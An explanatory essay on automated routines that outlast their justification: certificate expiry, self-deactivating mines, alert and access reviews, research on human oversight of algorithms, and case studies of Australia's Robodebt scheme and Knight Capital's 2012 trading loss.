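The shorter terms will also turn some renewal programs into lapsed routines. A program that renews every 60 days suits a 90-day certificate, because it leaves 30 days to fix any problem. It leaves only 4 days with a 64-day certificate, and a 45-day certificate will expire 15 days before the program runs. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two-thirds of the way through the term, which leaves 15 days on a 45-day certificate.

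### Mines that stop working

Some routines are so dangerous that nobody should be able to renew them. A landmine keeps operating without a new human decision, often long after the fighting that justified it has ended. In 1996, states addressed this problem by adopting Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Some of its strictest limits apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter.

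The protocol's technical annex requires these mines to have a self-destruction mechanism, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, which makes it inoperable when an essential component such as a battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

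Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that all activate and only just meet these limits. After 30 days, an average of 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 will not have destroyed themselves. After 120 days, an average of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 will still be live, so the back-up has to disable 99 of those 100. If mines fail independently, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one is still live at that point. The 99 disabled mines still contain explosive, and someone clearing the field may be unable to tell them from the live one.

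For other remotely delivered mines, chiefly those aimed at vehicles, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no time limits or failure rates. It does say that a mine should stop working when it no longer serves the military purpose for which the army placed it. A battery can't detect that, so for anti-personnel mines the protocol uses a fixed number of days instead. The mines may therefore stop working before or after the army stops needing them. If the army still needs the minefield after 120 days, someone has to decide again to lay mines there.

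The protocol generally allows hand-laid anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The army must normally clear the area before abandoning it.

### When expiry is dangerous

Stopping a mine protects people, but stopping a hospital alert may put them at risk. Suppose a routine's term is ending and nobody has answered the warnings. Let p be the chance that the routine is obsolete, C the harm if an obsolete routine continues, and S the harm if a needed one stops. Letting it expire is the better choice when:

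p × C > (1 − p) × S

If stopping a routine that is still needed does as much harm as running one that isn't, stopping is justified when the probability p that the routine is no longer needed is above one half. If an unwanted stop is 20 times as harmful, p has to be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. An unanswered renewal email is rarely such strong evidence, because the owner may be on holiday or have changed jobs.

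The size of S depends heavily on how soon people notice, and when email stops, they complain almost at once. On 31 August 2026, some customers' Outlook programs could no longer connect to Microsoft's email service. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) inferred from the error messages that Microsoft had let a certificate expire, although the outage Microsoft confirmed may have had another cause. An IT adviser told the site that customers had been phoning for help for the previous hour.

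A monitoring system can fail much more quietly. On 14 October 2026, Anodot, which sells software that monitors companies' data for anomalies, reported a critical incident affecting data collection and anomaly detection. Pingoru's *Expired Certs* (2026) lists the incident under expired certificates. Anodot noticed the problem itself, but a customer relying on alerts might have received none and assumed that all was well. A sepsis alert that expired overnight could mislead nurses in the same way.

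A good warning has to reach someone who will notice if the routine stops. It should go to several people, including some who use the results, since the person who set up the routine may have left. It should also come from a separate system, because a routine that has stopped cannot send a warning. Let's Encrypt advises certificate holders to monitor for missed renewals, even if they have automated renewal.

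A grace period gives people time to respond. Power Automate's 14-day period for flows without an owner is useful partly because the flow slows down, and somebody who ignored an email may investigate a slow service. But if the routine is obsolete, the delay prolongs any harm it does. A lapsed routine that does $100,000 of harm a year does about $8,200 of it in a 30-day grace period. That may be acceptable to avoid cutting off a hospital alert that is still needed, but 30 extra days would be hard to defend for a program that wrongly stops people's benefits.

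If the term still runs out, a safe fallback has to take over, and people have to know that it has. At the imaginary hospital, nurses would screen patients by hand, but only if a clear notice told them that the alert was off. If the hospital could not guarantee this, the alert should continue past its date while the overdue review went to a more senior person. This gives up the main advantage of expiry, since the senior person might also ignore the review, but it prevents an administrative oversight from removing a protection. Some laws are stricter and make a yearly audit a condition of using a system.

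Often the organisation can instead put the time limit on an exception to the protection. If staff mute an alarm during maintenance, the muting should expire so that the alarm comes back on even if everyone forgets about it. A raised alarm threshold or a temporary permission to skip a check should expire too. If the raised threshold at the Bhopal plant had expired after a few days, the alarm would have sounded again, and somebody would have had to decide again whether to silence it.

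## What reviewers do and what they miss

An expiry date can bring a routine back to somebody's desk, but that person may still renew it without much thought. A proper review has to answer five questions:

1. What was the routine for?
2. Does each recorded condition still hold?
3. What would happen without it?
4. Who is harmed if it continues?
5. Would we start it today?

The imaginary hospital's record already includes the purpose of its sepsis alert, which answers the first question. To answer the second, the reviewer goes down the list of conditions and writes beside each one the fact they checked and the date. An entry such as "nurses reached the bedside in 14 minutes on average in May" gives a later reader something to compare, which "still valid" does not.

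The third question is harder to answer because nobody can observe the same ward without the alert, but staff often have an opinion. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." One person's memory proves little, and the flag may have sped up some treatment without anyone noticing. Still, a remark like this is a good reason to read a sample of charts.

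The people harmed by a routine are often absent from its review. Nurses can complain about false alerts, but a patient who waited while a nurse answered one will probably never know why.

The last question, whether the hospital would start the alert today, changes who has to prove what. Someone proposing a new alert would have to show that it finds cases staff miss without interrupting them too often. An existing alert usually stays unless somebody shows that it does harm. Asking the question holds existing alerts to nearly the same standard as new ones. The standard can be somewhat lower for an existing alert because the hospital has already paid to set it up and train staff to use it, so the hospital could sensibly keep an alert that it would not pay to build now.

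### Performance and purpose

Reviewers can check whether a routine works (its performance) and whether it should run (its purpose). A sepsis alert could be very accurate and still add nothing because nurses already spot the same patients. If an alert is inaccurate but badly needed, the hospital should repair it. Reviewers at Moody's put most of their effort into performance.

Reviewers tend to focus on performance because the computer supplies the figures and a poor result suggests an obvious next step, such as retraining the model. It makes sense to review an alert's purpose first, since improving the alert is wasted work if the hospital then drops it. But the two reviews overlap, because judging whether an alert is worth having requires some idea of how many extra cases it finds.

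### Clickbusters

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Nashville, asked both questions in a programme called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes how volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, reviewed the alerts in Vanderbilt's electronic health records. Before the programme, 419 alerts appeared, or *fired*, a total of 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of these firings were interruptive. Users accepted the alert's suggestion in 9.1 per cent of the interruptive firings and 1.5 per cent of all firings.

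Each volunteer picked an alert and worked through ten steps:

1. Study when and why the alert fires.
2. Check how often it fires and how often users accept it.
3. Look up its history, including who built it and why.
4. See it as users do, by reading a random sample of firings and the comments people left when they overrode it.
5. Check the current clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all and, if so, how to improve it.
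7. Discuss the proposal with the people it affects, perhaps with a small pilot.
8. Make the change in a test copy of the system, and keep the old version.
9. Test the alert and release it.
10. Measure the results and share them.

Volunteers could not change alerts on their own authority. According to VUMC (2022), the programme's sponsors decided on each proposal or passed it to the relevant clinical committee. Two rounds produced these results:

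| | March–May 2020 | June–September 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 8 | 20 | 24 (some took part twice) |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer firings a week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

McCoy and colleagues report a reduction of 15.43 per cent, which is the sum of the percentages for the two rounds. As a share of the original weekly total, the reduction is 14.6 per cent. VUMC's article describes all the eliminated firings as interruptive, which is impossible because there were only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with. Many of the eliminated firings must therefore have been non-interruptive and taken less staff time than interruptive ones.

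One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the eliminated firings, or 57 per cent. Without its removal, the programme would have reduced firings by about 6 per cent. A primary care physician with no certificate in building alerts identified it. Vanderbilt's informatics team was already reviewing every alert once or twice a year, so unless this alert was new, the team had left it in place after at least one ordinary review. Somebody who saw patients and received such alerts may have found it easier to recognise that this one was useless.

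The programme took fairly little time. Its three leaders spent about 120 hours preparing training material and data, and volunteers spent from 2 hours to more than 20. But the study has no comparison group, and the first round coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals' work changed in many ways. McCoy and colleagues tried to correct for this using the unmodified alerts. If those fired 20 per cent less often after a round, the researchers counted only 80 per cent of the fall in the modified alerts.

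This correction works for turning an alert off, but it overstates the effect of changing one. Suppose a changed alert fell from 100 firings to 80, the same percentage drop as in the unmodified alerts. The change achieved nothing, yet the method counts 80 per cent of the drop, or 16 firings, as its effect. The estimate for the large alert doesn't have this problem because the hospital had turned that alert off.

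The scoring also favoured change. Each alert was ranked from 1 to 10 for burden and again for complexity. A reviewer's score was the sum of the two ranks, multiplied by the total points for the work done: 4 for analysis, 2 for design, 4 for building the change and 5 for evaluating it. Analysing, redesigning and rebuilding an alert with a burden of 10 and a complexity of 8 earned 18 × 10 = 180 points. Analysing the same alert and finding nothing wrong would presumably have earned 18 × 4 = 72. The top scorers won gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. Reviewers still left 32 alerts unchanged, so the incentive did not override their judgement.

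More fundamentally, the programme was designed to find annoying alerts, which are not always the obsolete ones. The burden score was the total number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive firings that users overrode. An alert that recommended an outdated treatment would score low if it seldom fired, or if clinicians trusted and followed it. McCoy and colleagues also report fewer firings without saying whether patients fared better or worse.

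A later Vanderbilt project used machine learning to find ways to improve alerts. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* estimates that the suggestions experts approved could eliminate 9.3 per cent of alert firings. The method learns from how users respond to alerts, so it is better at identifying when an alert should fire than whether the hospital needs it.

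### Rubber-stamping access rights

The clearest figures on weak reviews come from computer security. In an *access review*, managers check which employees may use which files and programs, and remove rights that employees no longer need. Like an automated routine, an access right continues without a fresh decision and can outlast its justification, for example when the employee changes jobs.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists estimated, on average, that 22.8 per cent of access rights in medium and large organisations were unneeded. In a case study the paper cites, reviewers removed 1.2 per cent. If both figures applied to the same organisation and every removal was correct, reviewers would catch about one unneeded right in 19. If reviews were yearly and misses were independent, the formula for imperfect reviews implies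 that an unneeded right would last more than 18 years on average. The comparison is rough, because the specialists were guessing and the organisation in the case study may have had fewer unneeded rights than most.

Groll (2025), a dissertation that includes a survey led by Kern, explains why a reviewer in doubt tends to approve a right. Somebody approved it before, presumably for a reason. If the reviewer wrongly removes it, an employee cannot work and complains, whereas a wrongly approved right usually has no visible effect unless someone abuses it.

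The volume of work makes this worse, since a large organisation may have hundreds of managers reviewing hundreds of thousands of rights. In interviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) found that reviewers also struggled with technical complexity, frequent reviews and exceptional cases. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, to show the context a reviewer needs, such as a person's job and the history of their rights. In an exploratory study with 340 participants, they compared it with two commercial systems on seven tasks. Participants using AuthzMap were more efficient on five tasks, but more accurate on only one and less accurate on another.

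### Automation bias and the critique of human oversight

Reviewers of automated routines can monitor a system too little because it seems reliable (*automation complacency*) or rely too heavily on its output (*automation bias*). *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and explains them in terms of attention. Both arise when people do several tasks at once and affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training does not eliminate them.

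A manager who reviews a reliable routine between meetings is working under these conditions. Warning that manager about automation bias may do little good. Setting aside time for the review addresses the cause more directly. However, most of the research concerns people monitoring a system as it works, which is a different task from a yearly review.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that many such policies are based on an unsupported assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Evidence suggests that they often can't. The policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and helps the agency avoid responsibility for harm. To illustrate the practical difficulty, Green said that people who check automated decisions about Gmail accounts have many cases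 and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green's evidence applies most directly to people who check individual decisions. Someone who reviews a whole routine once a year can study hundreds of cases together and may do better. Green's argument about legitimacy is easier to apply to annual reviews, since a signed review can reassure the public whether or not the reviewer examined anything.

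Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to get public approval of that justification, before they adopt the algorithm. This initial review of purpose would stop some routines that never had a good justification, but agencies would have to repeat it to catch those whose justification lapsed later.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the critique to the phrase "human in the loop", which they think companies and writers use to make systems sound safe. They cite a review of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow, because a better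 model can improve the combined result even if the model would still do better alone. The finding is a reason not to assume that a human check adds accuracy.

Other researchers accept much of Green's criticism and try to specify what good oversight requires. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which a radiologist might correct one report; systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. This partly answers Green, because a person who is poor at catching single errors might still notice a pattern. But their examples of systemic action are mostly ways to improve a system, such as recalibrating, redesigning or retraining it, so a team could follow them diligently without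 asking whether to retire it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for an effective overseer. The person must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. A reviewer of a lapsed routine may fail on any of these. For example, an owner may know everything about the routine and have full authority to end it, but not want to find a reason to because their department would lose money.

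### Remedies with and without evidence

Baumer and colleagues directly tested one common proposal, reversing the default. They gave 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, a description of an imaginary marketing department and asked them to review 160 access rights. Exactly half were unneeded. For one group the software preselected "keep" for every right, for another it preselected "remove", and for the third it preselected nothing. The reported averages for removals and accuracy imply these results:

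| Preselected answer | Unneeded rights left, of 80 | Needed rights removed, of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 21 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 16 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Preselecting "remove" led people to remove more rights, but the extra removals included about as many needed rights as unneeded ones. One participant who rejected everything accounts for about two of the 13 needed rights removed in that group. The groups differed significantly in total removals but not in the measures of quality. By count, the "remove" group caught more unneeded rights than the neutral group. Baumer and colleagues conclude that it caught fewer, but they rely on an average of percentages, which a few extreme reviewers can distort.

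Reversing the default therefore seems to change which mistakes people make without improving their judgement. This could still be worthwhile where wrongly keeping a right does much more harm than wrongly removing one. The students did not risk annoying colleagues and knew the department only from a one-page description, so the effect on real managers might be larger or smaller.

The evidence for smaller batches is limited. The specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected that dividing rights into meaningful groups would help with nearly every difficulty, but nobody in the study received a smaller batch. In the experiment, people who took longer reported more frustration, but their decisions were no better or worse on average. Faas and colleagues saw a related problem when they asked groups of three people to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about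 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These results are evidence of what people found bearable, but the workshops were not designed to measure which method caught more errors.

The case for requiring a written reason for continuing also rests mostly on argument so far. Writing a reason should make the reviewer think, and it gives the next reviewer something to test. But one specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a user who typed question marks into every compulsory note, which the software accepted. A more demanding form might ask for a fact and its source, though a reviewer determined to avoid the work could copy last year's answer. The requirement won't have much effect unless somebody reads the reasons.

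Banking supervisors expect independent reviewers for important models, and Clickbusters provides some evidence for using them. Someone outside the informatics team found the project's most wasteful alert. But McCoy and colleagues did not give the same alerts to outsiders and to the usual team, so the result may have come from the ten steps, the prizes or the extra hours. A reviewer from another department has less reason to protect a routine, but may not know which of its conditions are fragile.

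Planted test cases would show whether reviewers can detect a lapse. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm that a reviewer has had training and that a stop button exists. The other is an empirical test of whether the reviewer notices faulty outputs and acts on them. Langer and colleagues favour some combination of the two because empirical tests are expensive, but they have not tried it.

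An organisation could adapt the idea by adding invented routines whose conditions have lapsed to a reviewer's list. If the reviewer caught 3 out of 10, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 per cent. A small test can therefore expose a reviewer who misses everything, but it can't measure the detection rate precisely enough to set review intervals. It also covers only the kinds of lapse its designers thought of, so it won't reveal kinds that both they and the reviewer overlook.

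Organisations can look for weak reviews without planting anything. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, six people finished all 160 decisions within six minutes, or little more than two seconds per decision. Their average accuracy was 77 per cent, whereas changing nothing would have scored 87 per cent. Very fast reviews are therefore worth checking, even though time was otherwise unrelated to quality. Participants also judged their own performance fairly realistically, so asking reviewers how confident they are may help, at least if they can answer honestly without getting into trouble.

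*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical method for checking reviewers' decisions afterwards. It uses the rights that reviewers removed to find similar ones that they probably approved by mistake. For example, if most managers removed a payroll right from marketing staff, a manager who left it in place may have overlooked it. The method should work best when many reviewers are careful, because there are few removals to learn from when nearly everyone approves everything.

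### Removing something whose purpose people have forgotten

Reviewers under pressure to remove routines may also remove ones that are still needed. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton argued that the reformer should first find out why somebody put it there. A routine can look just as pointless when it is rarely needed or the person who built it has left.

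Even when no answer was preselected, the students in the access experiment removed about 8 of the 80 rights that people needed. Groll warns that usage records can mislead reviewers about rarely used rights. Inactivity rules can similarly stop a flow that runs only once a year. Usage records should cover at least one full cycle of the work, but even then they may miss the need for some protections, such as a plan for a flood.

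An employee who loses an access right they need will ask for it back, but people may not notice that an alert has been removed or has expired. Reviewers of protective routines therefore can't treat a lack of complaints after removing one as proof that nobody needed it.

Clickbusters had several safeguards against this. Reviewers looked up an alert's history, tried to find the people who had built it, and discussed changes with clinical leaders before making them. They also kept old versions in case they had to reverse a change. But McCoy and colleagues remind reviewers that "the status quo is not necessarily safe". If a routine could end only after someone proved it had never had a use, the most poorly documented routines would be the hardest to stop.

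A reviewer has to decide when they have searched enough for a routine's remaining purpose. Suppose there is an even chance that the routine has none, and that a careful search would find an existing purpose 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the routine is obsolete rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent. If wrongly stopping the routine is 20 times as harmful as wrongly continuing it, the reviewer needs to be about 95 per cent sure before stopping it, so one search is not enough. A second search that also found nothing would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, if it used different people and records.

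## Stopping a routine: who may order it and how it is carried out

A reviewer who is sure that a routine should end often lacks the authority to stop it. Someone with that authority has to give the order, and others have to carry it out without causing new damage. The Australian government ran a debt scheme called Robodebt for more than four years, although its own lawyers had questioned the method before it began. At the American trading firm Knight Capital, a runaway program ran for 45 minutes although staff had strong reasons to stop it quickly, and one of their attempts to fix it made things worse.

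### How Robodebt created false debts

Many Australian welfare benefits fall as the recipient earns more. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on their actual earnings for that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two sets of figures to find people who had earned more than they reported.

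A Royal Commission, the most formal kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the Robodebt scheme and reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the income figure from the employer evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit as if the recipient had earned that average every fortnight, and demanded the difference.

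Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. Mia has no job for the first half of the year and correctly receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000 in all. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is $1,000 each, and the benefit due on $1,000 is:

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

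The system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of Mia's 13 fortnights without work and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the bill to $6,435.

The answer would have been right if Mia had earned $1,000 every fortnight. It would also have been right if her employer had reported the dates of her job, because the system would then have spread her pay over only those 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

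Officers at the Department of Human Services used averaging before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real income. At that time, the department picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the inquiry considered averaging legitimate when other evidence showed that the average was representative.

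That evidence was the justifying condition for averaging. Robodebt kept the calculation but no longer required the evidence. Recipients now had to disprove the employer's figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not respond, the system averaged the figure automatically.

The department also began handling far more cases. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. About 60 per cent of the people in its 2015 pilots had not responded, so it could expect to calculate most debts by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had issued averaged debts to 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The department had compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand in 2014, and just over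 95 per cent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result gave officials no reason to trust averages without further evidence.

Robodebt is a better example of warnings failing to stop a routine than of a lapsed routine, because it was unlawful from the start. The law had always required the use of actual fortnightly income.

### Five years of warnings

The main warnings, as barnoldlaw and the Attorney-General's Department recount them, were:

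| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging might not comply with it | Officials left averaging out of the proposal, and Cabinet approved it in March 2015 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers reported many false debts, and the country's main welfare charity body explained the error to the minister | The government defended the scheme, suspended averaging in some cases and later resumed it |
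| 8 March 2017 | An appeals tribunal ruled that an average was not enough evidence for a debt | The Department of Human Services did not appeal and did not change its practice |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported technical problems but did not question the scheme's legality | Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | The Department of Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
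| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not prove the debt of a recipient named Masterton, who had gone to court | The Department of Human Services tried to end the case by cutting her debt to zero, and took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence | The minister received the advice five weeks later and announced on 19 November that averages alone would no longer be enough |

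A second recipient, Amato, had also sued. As part of the settlement with the government, the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The whole scheme, which the Royal Commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", closed on 30 June 2020. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It had budgeted for savings of $4.8 billion, but the scheme cost about $565 million more than it saved.

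Some of the warnings failed because officials concealed them. The first draft of the proposal for ministers described averaging, and the Department of Social Services objected. The Department of Human Services then took out the description but kept the averaging. The version that went to Cabinet stated that how the government assessed income would not change.

The Ombudsman's investigation might have exposed this. At first the Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion, written that January, which allowed averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. The Ombudsman accepted the department's assurances. The investigation made the scheme harder to stop, because each new critic had to explain why the Ombudsman had found nothing unlawful.

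The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in the other department in 2015 and one by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It sent neither official's case to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

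The department had other warnings but treated them as problems with individual cases. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. After losing a case, the department gathered other evidence about that person and recalculated the debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. Even suicides among people with alleged debts led at most to reviews of the individual case. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

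### Who could have stopped it

None of the bodies that questioned averaging could end it. The tribunal could set aside only the debt in front of it, the Ombudsman could investigate and recommend, and lawyers could only advise. The minister for human services and the head of the department had much more power, but they also had the savings target to meet.

The minister in early 2017 made the system easier to use and added a manual step before averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision to run the scheme, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problem and taken it to a more senior minister. Everyone below Cabinet could therefore regard the decision to stop as someone else's. A later minister gave the order in a single meeting. His diary note for 8 November 2019 records that he told the head of the agency to stop using the tax data to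 raise debts.

Naming a person with the power to stop a routine is not enough if that person would rather not know about the problem. In January 2017, the acting head of the Department of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the permanent head, one of the four people cleared of corrupt conduct, told staff to abandon the request and decided that the department should not receive an almost finished consultants' report on the scheme's defects.

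One remedy is to make a routine expire by default after a serious warning. If a lawyer advises that a routine is unlawful, for example, it would stop after 30 days unless a named person signed a statement of reasons for continuing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made the weaker recommendation that a department should either have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it or record why not. The Clayton Utz draft arrived on 14 August 2018, so under that rule the department would have had to have it finalised or record a reason by mid-November, a year before averaging ended.

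A deadline for stopping a routine would also let critics interrupt lawful programmes. A single ruling can be misleading, as the 114 decisions in favour of averaging show. The rule would be safer if it suspended only the disputed step and required a quick second opinion. The department could have stopped issuing averaged debts for a month while it asked the Solicitor-General, without interrupting anyone's benefits.

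### What Australia has changed since

The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Budget proposals should now include any legal advice on whether a plan needs new legislation, advice that Cabinet lacked in 2015.

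Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear way to challenge decisions, a plain explanation of how the system works, and rules that outside experts can inspect. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for federal agencies (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). In September independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review compulsory (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

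Parliament examines new laws that allow automated decisions. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), Senate committees will ask whether a computer would be making decisions that need judgement, or applying fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits. This check would not have applied to Robodebt, because officials never asked parliament to authorise averaging. The Royal Commission also proposed a body to "monitor and audit" automated decisions, but its recommendation does not mention a power to stop them. If the body found another scheme like Robodebt, it might still have to persuade a minister to act.

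### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in a morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble began in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A customer's order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it could stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anything started Power Peg again, it would no longer stop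 when the customer's order was filled. Power Peg had lost the check that once made it safe, as averaging had under Robodebt, although nobody meant to use Power Peg again.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on an order that determines which function SMARS runs. A flagged order would start the new function on an updated server, but Power Peg on one that had not been updated.

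Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. The word "disabled" may also have sounded reassuring to anyone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete.

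When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those requests were complete but did not relay this to SMARS. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in an account that collected unmatched trades. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

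The technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a fault, but it helps only if the earlier version is safe. Here, the earlier version contained Power Peg, and orders with the reused flag now started it on those servers too.

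In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold unintentionally. It lost an average of roughly $10 million for every minute the program ran. Other investors paid or received distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

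Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, which might have contained the loss if it had been connected to a system that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost at once. A limit that tight might occasionally have interrupted normal trading, but even a $200 million limit would have been reached in under a minute and a half. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

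Knight had missed the danger in its earlier reviews because it mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether unused code on the servers needed controls. In October 2011, a trading desk had accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost the firm almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

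### What a stop needs

A routine needs a named person who can order it stopped without first proving what is wrong. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff kept looking for the cause while the losses grew. Someone with clear authority could have disconnected SMARS and diagnosed the fault later. The person with this authority needs a deputy available whenever the routine runs, and some protection from blame if the alarm is false. In a case like Robodebt, they also need to hear warnings directly, not only through officials whose targets depend on the routine.

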